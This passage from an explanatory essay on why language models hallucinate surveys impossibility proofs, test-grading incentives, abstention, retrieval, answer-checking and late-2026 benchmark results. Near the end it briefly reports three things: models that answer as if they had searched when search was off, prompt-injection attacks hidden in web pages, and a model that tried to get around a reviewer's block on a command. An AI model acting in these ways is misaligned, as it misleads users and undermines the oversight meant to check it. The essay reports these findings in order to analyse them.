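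| A slip on a fact the model can state | Partly, because retrieval of the fact usually fails | Different answers to different wordings, and probes to some extent |
| A falsehood common in the training text | Probably yes, though none of these experiments isolated such errors | An outside source |

An error can belong to more than one row. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, the cause may be a misleading association, but the model may also be able to state the right answer. If it gives Sydney a probability of 35%, repeated sampling will produce conflicting answers. If the probability is 99%, repeated sampling almost certainly won't, but rewording the question might.

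Marcus and others are therefore wrong about the guesses, which made up most of the errors in the Wikidata test, but roughly right about errors by association, where the model does much the same thing as when it recalls a fact correctly.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters answering short questions. The leading commercial models may behave differently, but usually only their developers can read their activations. Larger models tend to know more facts, and developers increasingly train them to decline when they don't know. Both changes should reduce guesses about unfamiliar subjects. If they do little to reduce errors from misleading associations, which probes are worst at catching, better models will make fewer errors overall but a larger share will be of this kind.

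## Whether mathematics sets a floor under the error rate

Critics can argue, citing proofs, that some errors will remain however good detectors and training become. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from one such proof that developers should try to reduce and manage hallucinations rather than eliminate them. But the proofs rest on very different assumptions. Some cover every possible computer program but give no error rate, while others give a rate only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

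### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that takes any string of text and eventually outputs another. They imagine a world in which every input has exactly one correct output, which some program could compute. A model hallucinates in that world if, however long it trains, it gets at least one input wrong. They then use the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

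Suppose only three models exist, and people ask them three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The last row reverses the answers in bold, so A is wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3. The full proof does the same with infinite lists:

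1. List every model in some family, with each stage of its training as a separate entry. (All current language models belong to a family that a program could list in this way.)
2. List every possible input.
3. Let the correct output for the first input be anything other than what the first entry outputs, and continue in the same way down both lists.
4. Each entry then gets at least one input wrong. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained version is also on the list and has an input of its own.

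A small change to the argument makes every entry on the list wrong infinitely often. Suppose the correct output for the tenth input differs from the outputs of all the first ten entries, and the same pattern holds for every input. The tenth entry is then wrong on the tenth input and on every later one. The argument also works if the list contains the training stages of just one model. So for any model, there is a world in which it keeps making errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in real language models, whatever their architecture, training or prompts.

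The proof constructs a world in which every model on a given list makes errors, but the paper's conclusion is about the real world. The paper connects the two by saying that the formal world is part of the real one. However, the proof gives no reason to think that a model must get a question like the capital of Australia wrong, because the answer wasn't chosen to contradict the model. Even in the constructed world, some program can by assumption compute every correct output, but that program isn't on the list. The proof establishes that no single learner suits every possible world, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's conclusion about the real one.

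The paper also names some ordinary tasks that are too hard for language models, such as listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. There are about a quadrillion such strings of length 50, and the number doubles with each extra letter, which outpaces the running time of any existing model. But a model could truthfully reply that the list is too long to write out.

The diagonal argument relies only on the fact that language models are computer programs, so it applies equally to search engines, hand-written logical rules and the hybrid systems that Marcus recommends. If it showed that language models can't be fixed, it would show the same of any program built to replace them. It also doesn't depend on the same-process claim, because it concerns only a program's inputs and outputs. It would still apply to a model with a separate component for producing falsehoods.

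Xu and colleagues accept two limits on their result. A model that never answers never hallucinates, although one that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that gets information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database or a search engine. This second exception holds only if the source matches whichever possible world the model is in. A model with a fixed database is just a larger program, so the same argument applies to it.

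### Infinitely many errors at a tiny rate

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never give a user a wrong answer. Suppose that, from an infinite list of questions, half of all users ask the first, a quarter ask the second, an eighth ask the third, and so on. If a model gets the first 20 questions right and every later one wrong, it is wrong on infinitely many questions, but only about one user in a million receives a wrong answer.

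Suzuki and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that when inputs arrive with given probabilities, a model's chance of producing an unacceptable output can be made as small as desired, given enough good training data and suitable algorithms. They also point out that another impossibility proof, based on the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), is essentially a diagonal argument too. That proof therefore adds little independent support.

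Bowen Xu, who did not work on the 2024 paper, makes further objections in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). Most questions can be answered correctly in many different words, while the proof allows only one correct answer. Real prompts also have a maximum length, so their number is finite, and in theory a developer could include them all in the training data. In practice there are too many. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

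### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a numerical floor under the error rate for facts that follow no pattern. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. They make conditions as favorable as possible for the model by assuming that every statement in the training text is true, each document contains at most one such fact, and the world doesn't change. But false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another.

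They also assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies in real text. If we collect all the statements that the model generates with a probability of one in a million, each must on average make up one in a million of the statements people write. Calibration normally means instead that a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

The argument then has three steps:

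1. Estimate how much of what people write concerns facts that the training text lacks. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate. To see why, remove one fact from the training text at random. It is new compared with what remains only if it appeared just once.
2. If that share is 20%, a calibrated model must give statements absent from its training text a total probability of about 20%.
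3. The model can't tell which of those statements are true, and nearly all of them are false. So nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

With at least 99% probability over the choice of training text, the result is

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ M-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here M is the share of training facts that appear only once, F is the number of true facts of this kind, H is the number of possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when there are many possible falsehoods and the training set is large. If half of the lunch reports in the training text appear only once, about half of the lunch reports the model generates will be false. Miao and Kearns's experiment with film records is consistent with this.

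The floor applies only to such facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or to invent academic papers, since publications are usually mentioned several times. Models do invent papers, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause. In the study by Smith and colleagues, larger models gave far better references, which fits this explanation.

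This proof is the best support for Marcus's claim that models would make errors "even with perfect data", but it doesn't depend on errors and correct answers coming from the same process. It doesn't require a transformer, or even token-by-token generation, and it would apply equally to a calibrated model in which true and false statements had separate causes.

### Generating and judging

Kalai and colleagues later extended this result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They first proved a more general theorem, which connects a model's errors in generating text to the errors it would make in judging text.

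They imagine a test in which a classifier has to say whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem, in its version without prompts, is

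$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements it misjudges on the test. The subscript stands for "is it valid".
- |V| is the number of valid outputs.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the outputs to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and compare their total probability in the model with their total share of real text. The difference is δ.

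The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. If an error is misjudged as valid, the model's probability of outputting it is above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other kind of mistake is to classify a valid statement as an error because the model gives it too low a probability. Suppose such statements make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model must give a total probability of 30% to everything below the threshold. Valid outputs below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

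Suppose a user asks for someone's birthday. The valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates. If people who write about this birthday always give the date, four possible models would compare as follows:

| Model | Test statements misjudged | δ | Floor from the theorem | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right date every time | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |
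| Picks any of 365 dates with equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |
| Gives the same wrong date every time | 50.1% | 1 | None | 100% |

The model that guesses evenly is calibrated, because it never gives a date more probability than the evidence supports, and the theorem predicts its error rate almost exactly. The model that always abstains is no better at judging dates, but its δ is 1, which removes the floor. The last model also has a δ of 1 and is always wrong, so a high δ allows a low error rate but doesn't guarantee it.

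Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero. If a model gave its likelier outputs too much or too little probability overall, scaling all those probabilities down or up would improve its score on the pretraining objective.

### Working out the 20% figure

For birthdays and similar facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound, which again holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

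Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. Suppose s is 20%. Each birthday question has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.5%. If N is a billion, the third term is also about 0.5%. A base model (one that has had no post-training) that is perfectly calibrated will therefore get at least about 19% of birthday questions wrong. If N is only a million, the third term is nearly 12% and the floor falls below 8%.

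The paper also describes an algorithm that comes close to this floor. It memorises every birthday in the training text and picks a random date for everyone else, abstaining as often as the text does. With a billion examples, its error rate is at most about 20%.

The 20% is the share of sentences giving a birthday that concern people who appear only once. Suppose there are 1,000 such sentences, 200 about people who appear once and 800 about 80 people who appear ten times each. The share is then 20%, although 200 of the 280 people appear only once. The model may have memorised all 200 of those birthdays. The errors concern people who don't appear in the training text at all, and the 200 only help us estimate how often such people will come up. The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, so the error rate should be far higher for someone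 who asks only about her neighbours and much lower for someone who asks only about presidents.

### Why the authors deny that hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers only from a fixed list or a calculator and otherwise abstains. This system is consistent with the theorem because it abstains far more often than people do in writing, which makes its δ large.

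Developers of a useful model can take the same way out to a lesser degree. Post-training can move probability from guesses to "I don't know", and the result no longer matches the frequencies in the training text. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn readers not to take their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable. (Models still guess so often after post-training partly because most tests reward it.)

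A model can lose calibration in this sense without becoming worse at estimating how likely its answers are to be right. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, and at least 90% of those answers are right, it estimates its own reliability well. Its output still differs from its training text, in which people seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

However, abstaining doesn't help a model get more birthdays right, and training can't teach it a date that the training text neither contains nor implies. A model can avoid all wrong answers about such facts by abstaining, but it can't answer correctly much more often than chance unless it looks them up.

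### When identical processing forces an error

One of the paper's examples comes closer to what critics have in mind. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". In both cases it receives only the words "out of", so it must give the same probabilities for the next word. If it gives "his" 70%, it is right 70% of the time about the man and at most 30% about the woman. Whatever probabilities it gives, it will be wrong at least half the time, averaged over the two sentences.

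Here the same-process claim does set a floor. The two prompts produce the same computation, so whether the output is right depends only on which prompt was given. More training text about men and women wouldn't help. But a model that reads the whole sentence receives different inputs for the two prompts, so this floor doesn't apply to it.

The misleading associations that probes struggle to detect are a milder case. A model that names Chicago as Obama's birthplace receives the whole question, so it doesn't have to give the same answer as when a user asks where he taught law. Even if it processes the two questions similarly, it can learn to process them differently, which the two-word model can't do.

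### The open-world argument

In a 2025 paper, Bowen Xu rejects the diagonal argument but agrees with its conclusion. Xu treats hallucination as a problem of generalisation, or applying what a model has learned to new cases. In a closed world, new cases resemble the training data, and more data can reduce errors. In an open world, a system faces tasks nobody specified in advance, and the future may differ from the past. Xu illustrates this with a later variant of an example by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in which a turkey fed at the same time every day expects this to continue, but one day the farmer kills it.

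The paper distinguishes two kinds of hallucination:

- False memorization, where a model contradicts a fact in its training data. Developers can correct this in principle, because there are only finitely many such facts.
- False generalization, where a model extends its training data to a new case in the wrong way. Several extensions may fit the data equally well, and the model can't know which one is right. In an open world, the paper argues, errors of this kind are inevitable.

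For support, the paper cites the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method is better than another unless we assume something about the problems it will face. The theorem is correct but implies little about error rates, because we do assume that tomorrow's chemistry questions will resemble today's, and we are usually right. The argument shows that nobody can guarantee a model's answers to new questions, but a model without a guarantee may still be right 99.9% of the time. The argument also applies to people, who, as the paper says, have to generalize from limited experience too.

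One way to avoid errors that Bowen Xu considers is to answer "I don't know" to anything new. But a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, and nobody wants one that refuses. This is a good reason not to abstain from every new question, but it makes errors a consequence of wanting a useful system rather than a logical necessity. A model might also abstain selectively, working out 1 × 2, which follows from a rule, but declining to give a stranger's birthday, which doesn't. Kalai and Vempala think it conceivable that models can represent this difference.

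The other option is to train a detector to catch the model's errors. According to the paper, a detector must also generalise and will make errors of its own, so the problem moves from one program to another. That rules out a perfect detector, but if a model makes 100 errors and a detector catches 80 of them, users see only 20. The gain is smaller if the detector misses the same unusual cases that the model gets wrong, which seems likely when both learned from similar data.

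### Generating without mistakes in the long run

A different line of research studies whether a program that learns only from examples can ever stop making errors. It uses a game called language generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a collection that both players know. At each step, the adversary reveals a new string from the language. The program, called the generator, must then output an unrevealed string from that language. It wins if, after some finite number of steps, it never makes another error.

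Suppose the languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on. The adversary reveals 12 and then 18. The secret number must divide both, so it is 1, 2, 3 or 6. Any multiple of 6 is a multiple of all four, so the generator can safely output 24 without ever identifying the secret number.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can win for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This covers any collection of languages that computer programs can define, because there are only countably many programs. So learning from examples alone doesn't force a generator to keep making errors. However, the theorem gives no general limit on how long the errors last, and a winning generator may produce very little of the language. The original algorithm sometimes covered a vanishing share of it. A later algorithm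 covers at least half in the long run. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary's own examples may account for the other half. Kalai and colleagues summarise related results as showing that, for many collections, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove that some collections are impossible for a generator that must eventually stop making errors but possible for one whose error rate only approaches zero. A generator's error rate can approach zero even if it never stops making errors. For example, if it errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it has made 100 errors after 10,000 steps, a rate of 1%, and 1,000 errors after a million steps, a rate of 0.1%.

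The paper also finds true error floors. For any rate above zero, such as 30%, there is a collection that a generator can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. For another collection, the adversary can prevent a given generator from ever producing a correct string. Allowing errors doesn't always increase coverage either, since for one collection no generator can be sure of covering more than a vanishing share of the language, however many errors it may make.

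A generator could also keep its error rate low by repeating a few correct strings, much as a chatbot could by mentioning only famous facts. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore study a version of the game that forbids repetition and find floors at every rate there too.

All of these floors apply to uncountable collections, which are too large for their members to be numbered. An example with birthdays suggests why this matters. If there are infinitely many people, and each language is the set of true statements about their birthdays under one possible assignment of dates, then the collection of languages for all possible assignments is uncountable. An adversary who can predict the generator's guesses can then choose dates that make every guess wrong. The game doesn't let the generator say "I don't know". Birthdays follow no rule that a generator can exploit, unlike the multiples of a secret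 number. The once-seen-fact bound depends on the same difference, although it uses random facts instead of an adversary.

The game differs greatly from how a commercial chatbot is used, since a chatbot faces no adversary of this kind and can often consult a source. Like most of the other results, it also doesn't depend on the claim that errors and correct answers come from the same process, because its theorems apply to any generator, however it works internally.

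| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves possible | Depends on the same-process claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | One program that answers correctly in every possible world | A tiny error rate on the questions people ask, and no errors for a system that abstains | No |
| Once-seen-fact bound (Kalai and Vempala; Kalai and colleagues) | A calibrated base model that rarely errs on patternless facts when many of them appear only once | Lower rates through abstention, looking facts up or fuller training text | No |
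| Generation and judging (Kalai and colleagues) | A calibrated model that generates well but can't tell valid statements from errors, where errors are plentiful | Few errors where the model judges well, or where it abstains | No |
| Two-word model (Kalai and colleagues) | Getting two questions right when they need different answers but look identical to the model | Getting both right with a model that reads the whole prompt | Yes, because both answers come from an identical computation |
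| Open-world argument (Bowen Xu) | A guarantee that a model will generalise correctly to every new case | A low error rate while new questions resemble old ones | No |
| Generation in the limit (Panigrahi and colleagues) | Error rates below a fixed level for some uncountable collections | An end to errors for every countable collection, sometimes with narrower output | No |

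## What has lowered error rates, and by what route

Developers can get below the error rate of a freshly pretrained model in several ways without contradicting the theorems. They can train the model on more or better text, have it reason before it answers, teach it to decline, give it a source to read, or check its answers before anyone relies on them. A model that learns to decline gives no answer where it would have given a wrong one, while training on text or reading a source can lead it to the right answer. We therefore need to know how the number of right answers changed to interpret a fall in the error rate.

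### More training and more reasoning

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test, AA-Omniscience, that reports these numbers separately. It has about 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and graders record whether a model got each one right, got it wrong or declined to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model got right, so a model can't raise it by declining.

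The best accuracy has risen quickly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record of 57%, according to the newsletter writer karozieminski. By August, Artificial Analysis had measured 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 68% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October revision that removed the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the revised test, so the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was probably larger than three points.

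Memorising the company's published questions doesn't seem to have helped models much. Across 86 models, net scores on the published and secret questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. The scores don't show whether the gain came from larger models, better training text or something else. But these models answered more questions correctly, which abstention alone can't explain.

Reasoning in written steps can break one hard prediction into several easy ones, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 counted letters. It helps much less with facts that can't be worked out step by step. Fable 5.1, for example, got 68% at its highest reasoning setting and 67% at the next one down.

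Reasoning can also be expensive. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* compares results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. GPT-5.5 solved 85.0% at $1.87 per puzzle, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved 84.6% at $13.62, about seven times the price for nearly the same accuracy.

Training a model to reason can raise its error rate on questions unlike those it was trained on. Developers usually train reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and receives a reward whenever its final answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward doesn't penalise guessing. Training with it often makes models worse at estimating their own reliability and more likely to give wrong answers in subjects outside the training problems.

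This may partly explain why OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more often than the earlier o1, as OpenAI reported in 2025. If training raised the error rate, it may also be able to lower it, so o3's results don't prove that the errors are permanent, as some critics claim.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The same incentive exists in most tests of language models. Kalai and colleagues prove that when graders give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. The proof takes three steps:

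1. The model may not know which answer the grader will accept, but the grader will accept at least one from a finite list.
2. The chances of the answers on the list therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them has a chance above zero.
3. "I don't know" has no chance of earning the point, so that answer beats it.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* names eight widely cited tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, that use this kind of grading and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Companies advertise their models with these scores. Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for those three tests.

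Graders can encourage errors in other ways too. Many tests use a language model to judge the answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that such judges sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct, even in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers can score higher on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, because they have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without such a correction, a developer who tunes a model to the test may be rewarding it for adding claims, some of which will be false.

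A better rule is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs three points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

The average score is above zero only if p is above 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. A guess at a stranger's birthday loses almost three points on average. To set a different threshold t, the examiner deducts t/(1−t) points for an error, which is one point for a threshold of 50% and nine points for 90%.

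The right threshold depends on the use. Someone looking for pub quiz ideas might accept 50%, while a pharmacist would want far more than 90%. The instructions should state the penalty so that one model can serve both. The rule works only if the model estimates its chances of being right well. If it answers whenever it computes a confidence of 90% but is right only half the time, it loses a point per question on average.

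Damani and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold. They have the model give both an answer and a confidence, q, and they reward it for being right and for stating an accurate confidence:

$$\text{reward}=y-(q-y)^2$$

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. In general, stating the true chance, p, gives the highest average reward, which is p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by picking the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and how well the model's confidence matched its results.

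This training never rewards declining more than answering, since p² is never below zero. The model therefore gives its best guess and labels it with a probability. The label protects only readers who look at it, but it lets a user or a program decide which answers to ignore. The pharmacist and the quiz player can choose different cut-offs for the same output.

### Fewer errors on SimpleQA

The best-known example of abstention is Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA: o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card lists as its successor. Errors fell from 75% to 26%, while unanswered questions rose by 51 percentage points and right answers fell by 2. The newer model's lower error rate on this test therefore came from abstaining more often.

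The newer model declined selectively, though. If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random and kept its usual accuracy on the rest, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. The newer model declined just as many and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, which it could do only if something in its computation distinguished those questions from the others.

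Counting only right answers would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of three points per error, o4-mini would score -201 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score -56. Both would do worse than always answering "I don't know", which scores zero. So gpt-5-thinking-mini still guesses far too often for anyone who needs to be 75% sure of an answer.

The two models surely differ in more than their willingness to answer, so this isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* also estimates that the test has an error rate of about 3%, for instance because some questions are ambiguous. That is far too small to explain the fall in errors, but it is larger than the two-point difference in right answers, so we can't be confident that the newer model's caution reduced its number of right answers.

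### Looking things up

Retrieval changes the model's input but not how it generates text. If a program adds a passage giving Adam Kalai's birthday to the prompt, a model that never learned the date only has to copy it.

OpenAI tested five models with web browsing switched on, including gpt-5-thinking, o3 and o4-mini, and reported average hallucination rates of 0.6% to 5.7% across three tests of factual accuracy. Browsing presumably explains only part of the gap between these rates and o4-mini's 75% on SimpleQA without browsing, because the tests also differ in other ways.

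Some errors survive even when the model has everything it needs. The software company Vectara gives models short news documents to summarise and measures how many summaries contain information that the document doesn't. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reports the results from August 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini added something in about 0.8% of its summaries, Claude Opus 4.1 in 4.2%, Grok 4 in 4.8% and GPT-5 mini in 4.9%. These models can't have erred for lack of the facts, which were in the prompt. (Some of the additions may have been true, since the test counts anything unsupported.)

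In ordinary use, the search can fail too. Suppose a program finds the right passage 95% of the time, and the model reports it correctly in 98% of those cases. The user gets a right answer about 93% of the time, and perfecting the model's reading would raise that only to 95%. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, cites tests by the European Broadcasting Union in which AI assistants did much worse, misrepresenting news content in 45% of cases. "Misrepresented" may cover more than invented facts, so the figure isn't comparable with Vectara's, but it suggests that good results on tidy documents don't carry over to the whole task of finding and reporting information.

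A model may also answer as though it had searched when it hadn't. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Training evidently made the correct response, admitting that the model couldn't search, more common.

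Retrieval takes extra time and computation, and it exposes a model to whatever other people have written. We have seen that transformers tend to repeat a falsehood planted in the prompt. Reading the web also creates a risk that a page may contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the model. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra with 1,810 such attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for Sol. The attacks were curated, so ordinary pages pose much less danger.

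### Checking the answer

Developers can also leave the model as it is and reject its bad answers. Formal proof is the clearest example, because proofs in a language such as Lean are precise enough for a small program to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. If a model produces a valid proof in 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The checker rejects the invalid proofs, so the user sees either a valid proof or no proof.

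The model in this example has not improved and is still wrong 95% of the time. It produces correct and incorrect proofs by the same procedure, and the checker uses no information about how a proof was produced. Getting one result takes 100 attempts, and someone must also state the theorem in Lean. If they state it incorrectly, the model may prove a different theorem from the one they intended.

Few subjects have a checker this strict, but the one for scholarly references comes fairly close. A user who kept only the references that passed every check by the program Smith and colleagues used would see few invented ones. At the pass rates they measured, she would need about 33 suggestions from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to get ten that pass, or 14 from the 405-billion-parameter version. Looking them up by hand at three minutes each would take about 100 minutes for the small model and 42 for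 the large one. So better training reduces the time spent checking, even where checking is still necessary.

For most other tasks, the checker is a person or a second language model. In an Artificial Analysis test of legal work, three AI judges compare each document with its sources. A document that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. AI judges also make mistakes, as we saw with long answers in mathematics.

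A check also has to be binding. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a second model review certain commands before they run. In a test that began just after the reviewer had blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by attempting something very similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The reviewer judged safety, not factual accuracy, but a fact-checker would have the same problem if the first model could reword a rejected claim and resubmit it.

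### Error rates in late 2026

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models got more questions right than wrong when Artificial Analysis launched its test. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it rewards answering when a model is more than 50% confident. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. On the harder version from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

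The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't right. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. As karozieminski explains, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions, not 86%, because the rate covers only the 43% of questions that it didn't get right. GPT-5.5 had the most knowledge of any model at the time, and it also declined to answer much less often than these two rivals.

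A model can get a low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably can't recall much, had the lowest rate, 1%. On the October version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, 4%. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, which implies it got at most about 48% of the questions right and left about half or more without a full answer.

The published figures are enough to work out how three leading models divided their answers:

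| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (older, easier questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

(Carbon's shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Compared with GPT-5.5, Fable 5.1 got 15 points fewer wrong and 11 points more right, so most of the drop in errors was matched by a rise in right answers. Carbon got 32 points fewer wrong but only about 2 points more right. Nearly all of that difference comes from leaving more questions unanswered, as on SimpleQA. Those questions were well chosen, since about 93% of Carbon's full answers were right, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5.

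The table compares models from three companies rather than successive versions of one model, so it can't show how any of them reached its error rate. It does show that errors can fall by either route, and why the penalty matters. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible and checks them all should prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who will act on the answers unchecked should prefer Carbon.

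Opus 5.5 seems to fall in between. At its highest setting, it isn't among the three most accurate entries, so it got at most about 66% right. Since its net score was 48, it got at most about 18% wrong. GPT-6 Astra isn't in the top three for accuracy, net score or hallucination rate.

For Astra, OpenAI instead reports results on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. The improvement was especially large at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors and don't show how often Astra errs in normal use. Neither measure counts declined answers separately, so a model could improve on both by making fewer claims, without knowing more.

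Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview separate wrong answers from unsure ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the model's system card, reports that on a multilingual test of factual questions the model was wrong 12.1% of the time and unsure 55.2%, which leaves about 33% right. The 12.1% alone would give readers a much higher opinion of the model's knowledge than all three figures would.

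### When errors rose again

Newer models aren't always more accurate. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* summarises OpenAI's tests on thousands of prompts that resemble real conversations, with an AI grader that could search the web:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

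Both rates rose before they fell. The newest model made 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1, but only 27% fewer than GPT-5, so part of the improvement over GPT-5.1 only reversed an earlier increase in errors. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from Aigazine, a secondary source.

Vectara's test had a similar reversal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental added unsupported information in 1.1% of its summaries, but the version that replaced it did so in 2.6%. Users can also be moved to a less accurate model without choosing it. In August 2025, ChatGPT switched free users who reached their GPT-5 limit to GPT-5 mini, whose rate was more than three times as high.

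We would expect reversals like these if accuracy depends on many training choices, some of which conflict. For example, rewarding fuller answers may also produce more errors. A fix in one model doesn't necessarily carry over to the next, so each new version needs testing again.

### Gains without a separate error process

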